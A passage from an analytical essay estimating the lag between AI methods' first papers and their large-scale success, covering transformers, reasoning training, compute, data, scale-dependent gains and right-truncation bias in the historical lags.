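| Possible start | Lag in years (approximate) | Did AlphaGo use it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1989: Watkins's Q-learning | 27 | No |
| 1992: Williams's policy gradients | 24 | Yes |
| **1992: TD-Gammon** | **24** | A close relative: a value network trained on self-play |
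| 2006: Monte Carlo tree search | 10 | Yes |
| 2008: a convolutional network that imitated Go experts | 8 | Yes, in a much larger version |
| 2013: deep Q-learning on Atari | 2 | No |

Under the common dating rule, TD-Gammon is probably the best starting point because, like AlphaGo, it learned to value positions from self-play. That gives a lag of 24 years. The match is imperfect because TD-Gammon's network was shallow and was trained with a different update rule. Starting from Monte Carlo tree search gives 10 years, but tree search is not a neural network method, and by 2015 the strongest Go programs had long relied on it while playing only at amateur level. If the idea was the combination of all the parts, the lag is about zero, because the first paper on the combination already described the win over Fan Hui.

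Deep Q-learning itself had a short lag only if the 2015 *Nature* paper counts as a decisive large-scale success, which seems too generous. For that paper, DeepMind ran an improved version of its earlier program on more games, and hardly anyone outside reinforcement learning changed methods as a result.

Deep reinforcement learning probably did not become dominant in any form before companies applied it to language models. It dominated research on game-playing, and for a while it also had the largest training runs. When OpenAI compared the largest known runs in 2018, AlphaGo Zero's was the largest. But very few products used deep reinforcement learning, and researchers in vision, speech and language mostly kept training networks on data that people had made or labelled. One likely reason is that most useful work has no equivalent of the perfect simulators for Go and Atari, which can run millions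 of games and keep score.

Deep reinforcement learning reached a mass audience only as an addition to language models. OpenAI used it to tune ChatGPT to human preferences in 2022, nine years after the Atari paper and 30 after TD-Gammon. The algorithm it used was developed from policy gradient methods, not Q-learning.

### Transformers

The attention mechanism is older than the transformer. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added it to a translation network that read a sentence one word at a time, as an LSTM does. Attention let the network look back at individual words instead of relying on a single summary of the whole sentence. Researchers mostly used attention as an add-on to such networks until June 2017, when *Attention Is All You Need*, by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, introduced the transformer, which kept attention and removed the word-by-word network.

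In their design, the network computes three lists of numbers for each word: a query, a key and a value. It compares a word's query with the key of every word in the passage by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. It divides these scores by the square root of the lists' length, d, since very large scores would leave almost nothing for training to adjust. A function called softmax then turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and the word receives the average of all the values, weighted by those proportions. For all the words at once, this is

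softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values. (This Q has nothing to do with Q-learning.) Information can pass between any two words in one step, however far apart they are, whereas in an LSTM it has to pass through every word in between.

The transformer did well immediately. After three and a half days of training on eight GPUs, it scored 28.4 BLEU on a standard English-to-German translation test, more than two points above the best earlier system. A forecaster in 2017 would therefore have had much more evidence than one who read the first diffusion paper in 2015 or the neocognitron paper in 1980.

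OpenAI used the transformer for GPT-1 in June 2018, and Google used it for BERT that October. Both companies first trained the model on a large amount of unlabelled text and then adjusted it for each task with a smaller labelled dataset. BERT's success set off a "gold rush" towards ever larger language models, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023). GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights in early 2019, and the largest models had 11 billion that autumn and 17 billion by February 2020.

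GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes its approach as similar to GPT-2's, with a fairly straightforward increase in model size, data and length of training. But the results were very different. Without seeing any examples, GPT-2 had scored 55 on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, and GPT-3 scored 81.5. GPT-3 could also take on a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. On one trivia test, this was enough to match or beat systems trained specifically for such questions.

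| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 2017 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in the 2017 transformer paper | June 2017 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 1 |
| BERT-Large | October 2018 | 5.3 × 10^20 | 23 |
| T5-11B (Google) | October 2019 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 1,400 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 14,000 |

These figures are for single models. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, added up the compute for every model that Vaswani and colleagues trained for their paper, including variants testing individual design choices, and got about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. This leaves out any unreported failed experiments, so the true total was higher. GPT-3 used nearly 8,000 times Barnett's figure 35 months later, a doubling every 2.7 months.

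Cheaper chips explain very little of that growth. Barnett cites an improvement in computing per dollar of around 1.3 times a year, which comes to about a factor of two over the period. Most of the rest must have come from companies spending more. This wait differed from those for backpropagation and convolutional networks because the field had noticed the transformer and spent those three years making it bigger.

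The common dating rule gives the transformer a lag of three years, from 2017 to GPT-3, but there is a decent argument for one year, ending with BERT in 2018. AlexNet's decisive success was a benchmark win that changed what researchers in its field did, and BERT's was much the same. GPT-3 seems the better end point because BERT was still fairly small and needed a new labelled dataset for each task, while GPT-3 made scaled-up imitation of text look like a possible route to general AI. Ending with ChatGPT in November 2022 gives a lag of a little over five years.

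The starting date is also debatable. Counting from Bahdanau's 2014 attention paper instead of the 2017 transformer paper adds three years, making the lag six years to GPT-3 and eight to ChatGPT. Starting in 2017 is reasonable because the 2014 translator had only one part of the transformer, attached to a design that the transformer replaced. The neocognitron already had the overall architecture of later convolutional networks, so a forecaster can start that lag with the neocognitron, despite its different training method, without having to accept 2014 here. Still, the case for 2017 isn't strong enough to trust the three-year figure much more than the six-year one.

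### Reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning

The most recent completed case grew out of work on prompts. In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that large language models solved more problems if the prompt contained worked examples with the reasoning written out. A few months later Takeshi Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect by adding the words "Let's think step by step". Neither group changed the model's weights, but in March 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues did, with a method called STaR. The model writes out its reasoning for many problems, trains on the attempts that reached the right answer, and repeats the process. STaR was a simple form of reinforcement learning, and it is probably the right starting point under the common dating rule.

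OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model of this kind, in September 2024. It did far better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on hard science and mathematics questions. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes this to a new stage of "reasoning training" rather than to much more training compute. OpenAI published few details, but the Chinese company DeepSeek fully described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025.

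DeepSeek began with an ordinary language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. For each problem the model wrote 16 solutions, and a program checked the final answers, giving a reward r to each. The training algorithm then calculated how much better or worse each solution was than the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

It made the solutions with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose four of the 16 solutions are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution gets an A of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. This is a policy gradient method, from the same family that AlphaGo used in self-play.

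DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without human-written examples of good reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions also became much longer, and it began to recheck its own work. Its writing was awkward to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for the released model DeepSeek added some human-style examples and further rounds of ordinary training.

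The reinforcement learning stage used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*. That is nearly twice the entire training compute of GPT-3, but only about 20% of the compute DeepSeek had used to pretrain the base model. The stage cost around $1 million, while leading companies often spend tens of millions on pretraining a model, as Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* points out.

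Compute for reasoning training grew very fast at first. OpenAI's o3 used about ten times as much as o1, which came out four months earlier. According to the philosopher Toby Ord, benchmark results for GPT-5, released in August 2025, are consistent with another tenfold increase. In May 2025 Epoch AI predicted that this pace could not last long. Once reasoning training took up a large share of total training compute, perhaps within a year, it could grow only as fast as the total, which was then growing about fourfold a year.

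Companies publish too little to check this prediction directly, but one recent disclosure supports it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. If that covers every stage, their reasoning training used at most about 170 times as much compute as R1's. Tenfold growth every four months from R1's level would have passed 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2026, so the early pace cannot have lasted, at least at Anthropic. Compute may understate the progress, since reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues.

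By 2026 the method was in general use. Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that by February Scale AI, which supplies training data to DeepMind, Meta and Apple, was working mostly on reinforcement learning. In November Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, likened the cost of the full post-training process to the cost of pretraining in early 2023, when pretraining was becoming too expensive for most researchers. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, thinks that long chains of reasoning learned through reinforcement learning have probably sped up AI progress in general.

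The common dating rule gives a lag of two years, from STaR in 2022 to o1 in 2024. The lag is three years if it ends with R1 in 2025, when other companies could copy the method.

### A new stage on an old base

Reasoning training is arguably a new paradigm, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it one in January 2025. It is a form of learning from experience, and it has produced a lot of progress. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came from reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining.

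But each of these models was first trained to imitate human text, and the method would barely work otherwise. If all 16 solutions to a problem are wrong, they all receive the same reward, so none is better than the group's average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A base model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time will get at least one right answer in 16 tries about 93% of the time (1 − 0.844^16). A model with a one-in-a-million chance per try would need tens of thousands of such groups to get a single right answer. A network with random weights would write random strings of characters and do far worse. AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because every game of Go has a winner, so even games between two very weak players gave it something to learn from.

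Reasoning models still use the transformer and are still pretrained to predict the next word. A successor would have to replace imitation as the main route to more general AI, and reasoning training has not done that. This judgement could change if reinforcement learning came to account for most of the compute and most of what models can do.

Starting from an existing model also helps explain why the lag was so short. DeepSeek could add about $1 million of reinforcement learning to a model it already had, and OpenAI could do the same with GPT-4o. A successor built on existing language models might spread just as quickly, but one that had to train its own base model from scratch would not have this advantage.

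## What the ideas were waiting for: computing power, data and missing parts

Convolutional networks took 32 years to reach scale, while reasoning training took two. To judge which of these a successor to language models would resemble, a forecaster has to know what convolutional networks lacked. Researchers have blamed slow computers, missing techniques and a shortage of data. More recently, some have argued that certain methods far outperform their rivals only in large training runs, so nobody can tell how good they are without paying for one. These causes overlap in nearly every past case, but they are worth separating because money fixes some much faster than others. A company can quickly rent more chips, but an insight that nobody has had yet could take any amount of time.

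### Computing power

The best evidence that backpropagation was held back by slow computers is the digit-recognition record that Schmidhuber's group set in 2010. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether deep networks failed under plain backpropagation or had just never been trained for long enough. They used the simplest kind of multi-layer network, with no convolutions or preliminary training stage, and ran it on a graphics card that did the main calculations 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. Their best network had 12 million weights and misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits (0.35%). The previous record, from a more complicated method, was 0.39%.

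Training that network took 114.5 hours with the graphics card and would have taken about six months without it. The team estimated that processors were at least 20 times slower in the late 1990s, when researchers first tried such networks on these digits, so the same run would have taken ten years or more then.

The learning algorithm had hardly changed since 1986, so this is close to a controlled test of faster chips, but two other things had changed. Before each pass through the data, the team stretched and rotated the training images, partly with a distortion method from 2003, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Graphics cards had also become easier to program. Until 2007, using one for anything but graphics meant rewriting the calculation as drawing operations. Two groups had run neural networks that way by 2005, with modest speed-ups. Then Nvidia released CUDA, a general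 programming language for its cards, and the team set its record three years later.

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues more generally that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. A conventional processor handles instructions largely one after another and fetches its data through a single narrow channel. Neural networks consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, whose many simple operations a chip could do at the same time. Graphics cards happened to be good at this because video games need it too. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics cards.

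Researchers had known since the early 1980s that neural networks would benefit from parallel hardware, and several groups built some. Many of the machines suited the logic-based AI that was then popular, and the chips meant for neural networks had too few buyers to pay for new versions. The standard AI languages, LISP and Prolog, were also awkward for neural networks, and good software tools for such networks began to spread only in the 2000s.

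Hooker admits that it is hard to say whether a given idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The evidence is strongest for backpropagation, because Cireşan's group ran it on new hardware and set a record. It is weaker for modern examples such as capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to fix some faults of convolutional networks. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built for matrix multiplication. That may have held them back, but nobody has shown that they would have succeeded on other chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that hardware tuned to transformers could also be holding back text diffusion, which produces a passage by gradually removing noise instead of writing one word at a time. The transformer clearly benefited from suiting chips that companies were already buying in large numbers.

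The kind of arithmetic a successor needs matters more than the amount. LeCun's world models are neural networks and would run on today's chips, and some people argue that existing data centres would remove the wait altogether. A method that needed a different kind of chip would take longer to reach scale. Hooker wrote in 2020 that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and manufacturers want a use that will last more than three years before they start. Hardware based on new materials takes 10 to 20 years. AI companies can now easily afford to develop a new chip, but they can't shorten the development time as easily, and somebody would first have to convince them that the idea worked.

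### Missing parts

The networks of 1989 needed more than faster chips to reach the results of 2012. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network that LeCun's team had trained to read postcodes, to test how much newer techniques would have helped. The original took three days to train on a Sun workstation, and his took about 90 seconds on a laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster. The original images are probably lost, so Karpathy used the same number of digits from MNIST, shrunk to the same size. The rebuilt network misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, against 102 for the original.

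Karpathy then added newer techniques one at a time, keeping the network small enough for a 1989 computer.

| Version of the 1989 network | Digits misread (of 2,007) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt as published | 82 | 4.09% |
| + an error measure designed for sorting into categories | 87 | 4.38% |
| + a newer rule for adjusting the weights (AdamW) | 72 | 3.59% |
| + training images shifted by up to one pixel | 43 | 2.19% |
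| + dropout and simpler units | 32 | 1.59% |
| Rebuilt as published, with about seven times as many training images | 54 | 2.74% |
| All the newer techniques and the extra images | 24 | 1.25% |

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them.

These results give a rough estimate of how much the techniques and the extra images each contributed. Together they removed 58 errors. The techniques removed 50 when Karpathy added them first and 30 when he added them after the extra images, an average of 40. The images removed 28 when added first and eight when added second, an average of 18. By these averages, techniques account for a little over two-thirds of the improvement and data for a little under one-third. But this split counts the shifted images as a technique. They produced the largest single gain, and they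 are an easily made substitute for more data. Counting them as data would reverse the split, so that data accounted for roughly two-thirds of the improvement or more.

All the new techniques together would have lengthened the 1989 training run from three days to about 12, so LeCun's team could have used them if anyone had thought of them. Training with the extra images would have taken three months on the Sun workstation, because Karpathy's run with them showed the network about five million images, counting repeats, 30 times as many as the original run.

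Computers in 1989 were too slow to train a much bigger network. From Karpathy's figures, the original training run took about 10^10 multiplications of a signal by a weight. Cireşan's group reports more than 10^15 weight updates for a trained network, roughly 100,000 times as many. At the speed of the Sun workstation, that would have taken more than 700 years. Karpathy also concluded that further progress in 1989 would soon have required a bigger computer. On a small problem, then, missing techniques and a lack of data explain much of the gap between 1989 and now, but no techniques known today would have made the large networks of the 2010s possible on a 1980s computer.

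Other methods were also missing parts. The LSTM went about three years without its forget gate and nine without CTC, the training method behind its speech results. Diffusion models are probably the clearest case, because graphics cards and large image collections already existed when the first paper came out in 2015. Chips kept improving over the next five years, but researchers started paying attention largely because of a better way of setting up the training.

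Missing parts seem to matter most before a method works well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post whose author acknowledges a lack of experience in training language models, estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer, have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of ten at most. That is about 30% a year, and much less than the gain from switching to transformers. If a successor follows this pattern, most of the uncertainty lies in the period when the method exists but does not yet work properly. An outsider cannot tell how long that period will last, because a method that lacks one small part looks much the same as one that will never work.

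### Data

After the Atari result, Alexander Wissner-Gross proposed in the Edge essay *Datasets Over Algorithms* that AI breakthroughs had mostly been held up by a lack of data. The essay compares the age of the main algorithm with the age of the dataset for six famous successes.

| Success | Algorithm | Age in years | Dataset | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts | 3 |
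| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion words and symbols from the web | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies photographs, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
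| DeepMind's Atari program, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | More than 50 Atari games | 2 |
| **Average** | | **18.2** | | **2.7** |

Wissner-Gross suggests that the algorithms behind breakthroughs have often already been published, and that a good dataset makes the breakthrough possible. If so, a field could progress much faster by building datasets instead of inventing algorithms.

The averages would look much the same even if data had never been the obstacle. Research groups often build a dataset for the task they hope to solve, and everyone moves to a larger one when it appears. If a field gets a better dataset every four or five years, almost any breakthrough will use one younger than that, whatever caused the delay. Winning systems also nearly always run on recent hardware, so a table of hardware ages would appear to show just as strongly that computing power was the limit. Deep Blue, for example,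 ran on chips that IBM had built for chess, and these probably mattered more than its collection of old games.

The Atari row is the weakest. The games were already decades old, but software that let learning programs play them easily appeared only two years before DeepMind's success. DeepMind's program also produced its own training data by playing.

A better test is to look for cases where the data arrived long before the success. MNIST, for example, had been available for 12 years when Cireşan's group set its record, and the graphics card made the difference. ImageNet is less clear-cut. The runner-up in 2012 had the same 1.2 million labelled photographs as AlexNet and made over 70% more errors, so the data was not sufficient. It was probably necessary, though, since a network with 60 million weights would have memorised a much smaller collection. Convolutional networks therefore needed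 both data and chips, and nobody can say how much of the 32-year delay was due to each.

Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* makes a similar case for language models. AlexNet made it possible to learn from ImageNet, transformers from the text of the web, training on human preferences from people's ratings of answers, and reasoning training from programs that check answers automatically. The essay adds that without transformers, researchers might have learned from the web with LSTMs or some other design. It cites a group that spent about a year adjusting a different kind of network until it matched a transformer trained on the same data. This shows that another design can replace transformers, but not that LSTMs could have, and the experiments on scale described below suggest that trying would have taken an enormous amount of computing power.

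In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, tried to measure the contribution of data directly. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the improvement in data over those years had the same effect as a 12-fold increase in compute, and the improvement in recipes had the same effect as a 3.7-fold one. They acknowledge that careful selection of text may matter less for larger models, and much of the work on recipes served to make very large training runs possible. The experiment is also limited as evidence about lags, because the 2019 recipe, GPT-2, was already a transformer. It measures how an established method improved and leaves out the arrival of a new one.

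How much a lack of data would delay a successor depends on what the successor learns from. LeCun's approach can use video, and people upload about 500 hours of it to YouTube every minute, according to Freethink. A system that learns from experience makes its own data but needs somewhere to act and a way to measure success. Both exist for mathematics and programming but are much scarcer for running a business or for household robots. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) finds no convincing case for a shortage severe enough to stop AI progress from accelerating, though it expects shortages to slow progress. Data seems more likely to determine which fields a successor works in first than whether it works at all.

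### Ideas that pay off only at scale

A scale-dependent improvement is a better method whose advantage grows with training compute. If such improvements are common, people need computing power both to run a known idea and to see that it is any good.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same web text. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million weights and the LSTMs between 1.6 million and 20.5 million, which is tiny by current standards. For each design, the team searched for the best learning rate (the size of the adjustments during training) at 11 different sizes. It then measured how the loss, a model's average error in predicting the next word-piece, fell as training compute C increased:

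transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is the team's estimate of the error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The transformer's exponent is larger, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to bring its loss within 3.4 of that minimum, and 29 times as much to bring it within 2.5. Setting the two formulas equal shows that the transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 1.9 whenever the LSTM's compute grows tenfold. The team's extrapolation gives an advantage of about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer came out.

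Most other improvements did not depend on scale in this way. When the researchers undid four changes made to the transformer since 2017, they found a difference of only 1.33 times, which barely varied with scale. The other large scale-dependent gain came from the Chinchilla rule of 2022 for dividing compute between a bigger model and more text. When the results are extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, the transformer and this rule account for 88% of the gain the team could trace, measured on a logarithmic scale.

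The 77 is less certain than the 7.9 and the 29 because it is extrapolated from small models. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the LSTM runs in an earlier version of the study stayed below 10^17 FLOP, while the largest model in the 2017 transformer paper used more than 200 times as much. That version also put the 2017 advantage at 91 times, not 77. Longer extrapolations are even less certain. The team estimates a total of 3,360 times for all improvements up to 2023, but changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter either way gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Few people have studied how best to train large LSTMs, so better settings might also shrink the gap.

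Still, Gundlach and colleagues cite two separate estimates of the transformer's advantage at about that scale, 60 times and 20 to 50 times. It therefore seems fairly safe to say that the advantage in 2017 was several dozen times, though the exact figure is uncertain.

The same formulas show how a good idea can look ordinary at small scale. Extrapolated to less compute, they put the transformer and the LSTM level at around 10^13 FLOP, with the LSTM ahead below that. LeCun's 1989 network took less than 10^11 FLOP to train, so someone comparing the two designs with that much compute would have concluded that the transformer was worse. The crossing point itself means little because it is far below the range the team fitted. But for any two methods whose curves have different slopes, the one that is better at large scale may be slightly ahead, level or behind at the scale researchers with small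 computers can test.

Small tests can also make an idea look better than it proves to be at scale. Many researchers have claimed that their replacements for AdamW, the usual rule for adjusting a language model's weights, make training 1.4 to two times faster. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) compared ten such rules after careful tuning. The best sped up training by 1.4 times for models with 100 million weights, but by only 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten network designs and found that the best one changed with scale. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but disappointing at large scale. Companies therefore have good reason to distrust promising small results, and they would distrust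 a true successor's early results too.

Some methods have something closer to a threshold below which they don't work. Reasoning training teaches a model nothing until the model can sometimes solve a problem unaided, so it would probably have been useless on GPT-2. In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, Tillman thinks this method probably keeps improving with scale but finds no conclusive evidence.

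Tillman also concludes, more hopefully, that a scale-dependent idea becomes harder to miss as compute grows. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by so much that its inventor would almost certainly notice. More compute could therefore shorten the discovery wait as well as the lag, as long as somebody tries the idea.

### What it costs to show that an idea works

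Many of the experiments behind good ideas in deep learning needed little compute, which is surprising if such ideas look ordinary until compute is large. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half with no more hardware than eight H100s, a common type of AI chip. Nine needed almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

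The list includes only the experiments that the inventors of successful ideas published, so it leaves out failed attempts and later studies that checked whether an idea still worked in bigger models. These can cost far more than the original experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only around $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released. Much of the rest paid for experiments, including ones that failed. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of compute have little reason to use it sparingly, so some of the 36 papers could probably have made their point with less.

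The count also gives every innovation equal weight. Most of the 36 are refinements to the transformer or ways of running it on many chips, and only the transformer itself replaced a dominant method. It was also among those that needed the least computing power, and its experiments fitted on a single machine.

This is consistent with the finding that the transformer's advantage depends on scale, because by 2017 ordinary research hardware was already well past the point where transformers and LSTMs would have performed about equally. The transformer needed perhaps one-seventieth of the LSTM's compute for the same result, an advantage easy to demonstrate on one machine. The advantage kept growing afterwards, but nobody had to wait for that growth to be convinced.

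The Chinchilla rule is the opposite case. It replaced a rule from 2020, and Forethought reports that the two give nearly the same results at around 10^20 FLOP. In today's largest runs, the new rule is worth a factor of ten or more in compute. Finding the mistake in the old rule required training many large models. Barnett estimates that these experiments used about 10^23 FLOP, some 2,600 times the compute used for the transformer paper and a third of that used for GPT-3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* says the error likely survived for two years because it did little harm until training runs became huge, and because detecting it took so much compute.

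The cost of proving that a new method is better therefore depends on the scale at which it overtakes the old one. If a university can afford that scale, a small group can show the advantage in one paper, and the lag can be short. If the new method pulls ahead only at the size of the largest training runs, only a handful of companies can run the test, and each would have to bet on a method that had looked no better than the old one in every cheaper trial. Costs are also rising. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, Barnett finds that the amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If that continues, the typical requirement will reach about 10^24 FLOP in 2028, roughly three times the compute used for GPT-3's entire training run.

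It is unclear whether a successor would need little compute or a lot. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* expects the next paradigm to need very little, in which case almost anyone could demonstrate it. But Barnett's list cannot rule out a successor that needs a lot, because the list would omit any idea that was dropped after a disappointing small test. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods may do worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale. If the successor is one of these, the first paper on it may already exist and report a negative result.

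## Whether the lags are getting shorter

Listed by date of publication, five well-known cases seem to show lags falling from decades to a few years.

| Method | First working paper | Decisive large-scale success | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1986 | AlexNet, 2012 | 26 |
| Convolutional networks | 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 | 23 |
| LSTMs | 1997 | Google's voice recognition, 2015 | 18 |
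| Deep Q-learning to AlphaGo | December 2013 | Match against Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 2.3 |
| Transformers | June 2017 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 2.9 |

The table applies the common dating rule, but two of its choices are debatable. It dates convolutional networks from LeCun's postcode network, and starting from the neocognitron would make the lag 32 years. The AlphaGo row joins two different methods. Counting from TD-Gammon instead would make that lag 24 years and leave the transformer as the only short lag in the table.

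A table built this way would show the lag falling even if ideas took as long to reach scale as they always had. The lag in this table falls by a factor of nine in about 30 years, which would suggest, if taken at face value, that a successor published today might take over before 2030.

### Right truncation

The table includes only ideas that have already reached scale, because an idea that is still waiting has no lag to record. An idea from 1986 could appear with any lag up to 40 years, but one from 2017 can appear only if its lag was nine years or less. If it takes 20 years, nobody can add it until 2037. This bias, called right truncation, means the recent rows can show only short lags, however long recent ideas typically take.

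Epidemiologists had the same problem in the 1980s, when they tried to estimate how long people carried HIV before developing AIDS. Patients infected by blood transfusion were especially useful, because hospital records gave the date of infection. But the register of AIDS cases listed only people who were already ill. In 1985, it included people infected in 1983 only if they had fallen ill within two years, and left out those who would stay well until 1993. So a simple average of the registered cases came to only a few years, and recent infections appeared to progress faster than older ones. The typical time for untreated adults turned out to be about ten years.

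The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a simple case. Suppose that lags have always followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 15 years. This means that an idea still waiting has the same chance of reaching scale every year, about 6.4%, no matter how long it has waited. Let μ be the mean and c the number of years since publication. Adding up the lags of all the ideas that finish within c years and dividing by their number gives

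mean lag of finished ideas = μ − c/(e^(c/μ) − 1)

For ideas published in 1986, c is 40. By 2026, 93% of them have reached scale, with a mean lag of 12.0 years. For ideas published in 2017, c is 9, and only 45% have reached scale, with a mean lag of 4.1 years. The mean lag seems to have shrunk by two-thirds, even though the underlying distribution of lags is the same for both years.

The next table compares this calculation with the real cases. It adds diffusion models and reasoning training, which also have finished lags. The last column assumes a true mean lag much longer than 40 years. Finished lags are then spread almost evenly over the time available, c, so they average about c/2.

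| Method and year of first paper | Actual lag | Expected if the mean is always 15 years | Expected if the mean is always very long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, 1986 | 26 | 12.0 | 20 |
| Convolutional networks, 1989 | 23 | 11.6 | 18.5 |
| LSTMs, 1997 | 18 | 10.1 | 14.5 |
| Deep Q-learning to AlphaGo, 2013 | 2.3 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Diffusion models, 2015 | 7 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Transformers, 2017 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
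| Reasoning training, 2022 | 2 | 1.9 | 2 |

The four lags that began after 2010 average 3.6 years. Even if the mean lag had stayed at 15 years, the lags observed so far would average only 4.1, because slower ideas from the same period have not reached scale yet. The short recent lags are therefore not evidence that lags are getting shorter. The transformer's lag of 2.9 years is not unusual either. Under the same assumption, 39% of the 2017 ideas that had reached scale by now would have done so in that time or less.

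Recent cases are also very weak evidence about the true mean lag. If the mean were 30 years instead of 15, the expected observed lag for ideas from 2017 would rise only from 4.1 to 4.3 years. The average of recent lags therefore depends mostly on how recently the ideas came out.

The older lags fit less well. They average 22 years, twice what a constant mean of 15 years would produce. A much longer mean would close most of that gap, and it isn't far-fetched, since most published methods never reach scale. Even then, the three old ideas took somewhat longer than expected to reach scale. But two of them reached it with AlexNet, so the three lags are hardly independent.

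### How old small innovations were when companies adopted them

Seven cases are very few, but Barnett's catalogue of the pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 has 36, each with its publication date. Comparing these dates with the release dates of the Llama and DeepSeek models shows how old an innovation was when one of the two companies first used it in its series. The last column below gives the greatest age an innovation could have reached by 27 December 2024, when DeepSeek released the newest model in the catalogue.

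| Innovation | Published | First used in | Age in years | Greatest possible age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits text into word-pieces) | August 2015 | LLaMA 1, February 2023 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Transformer | June 2017 | LLaMA 1 | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| RMSNorm (keeps signals in a network at a steady size) | October 2019 | LLaMA 1 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Grouped-query attention (saves memory when a model runs) | May 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
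| Multi-token prediction (predicts several word-pieces at once) | April 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

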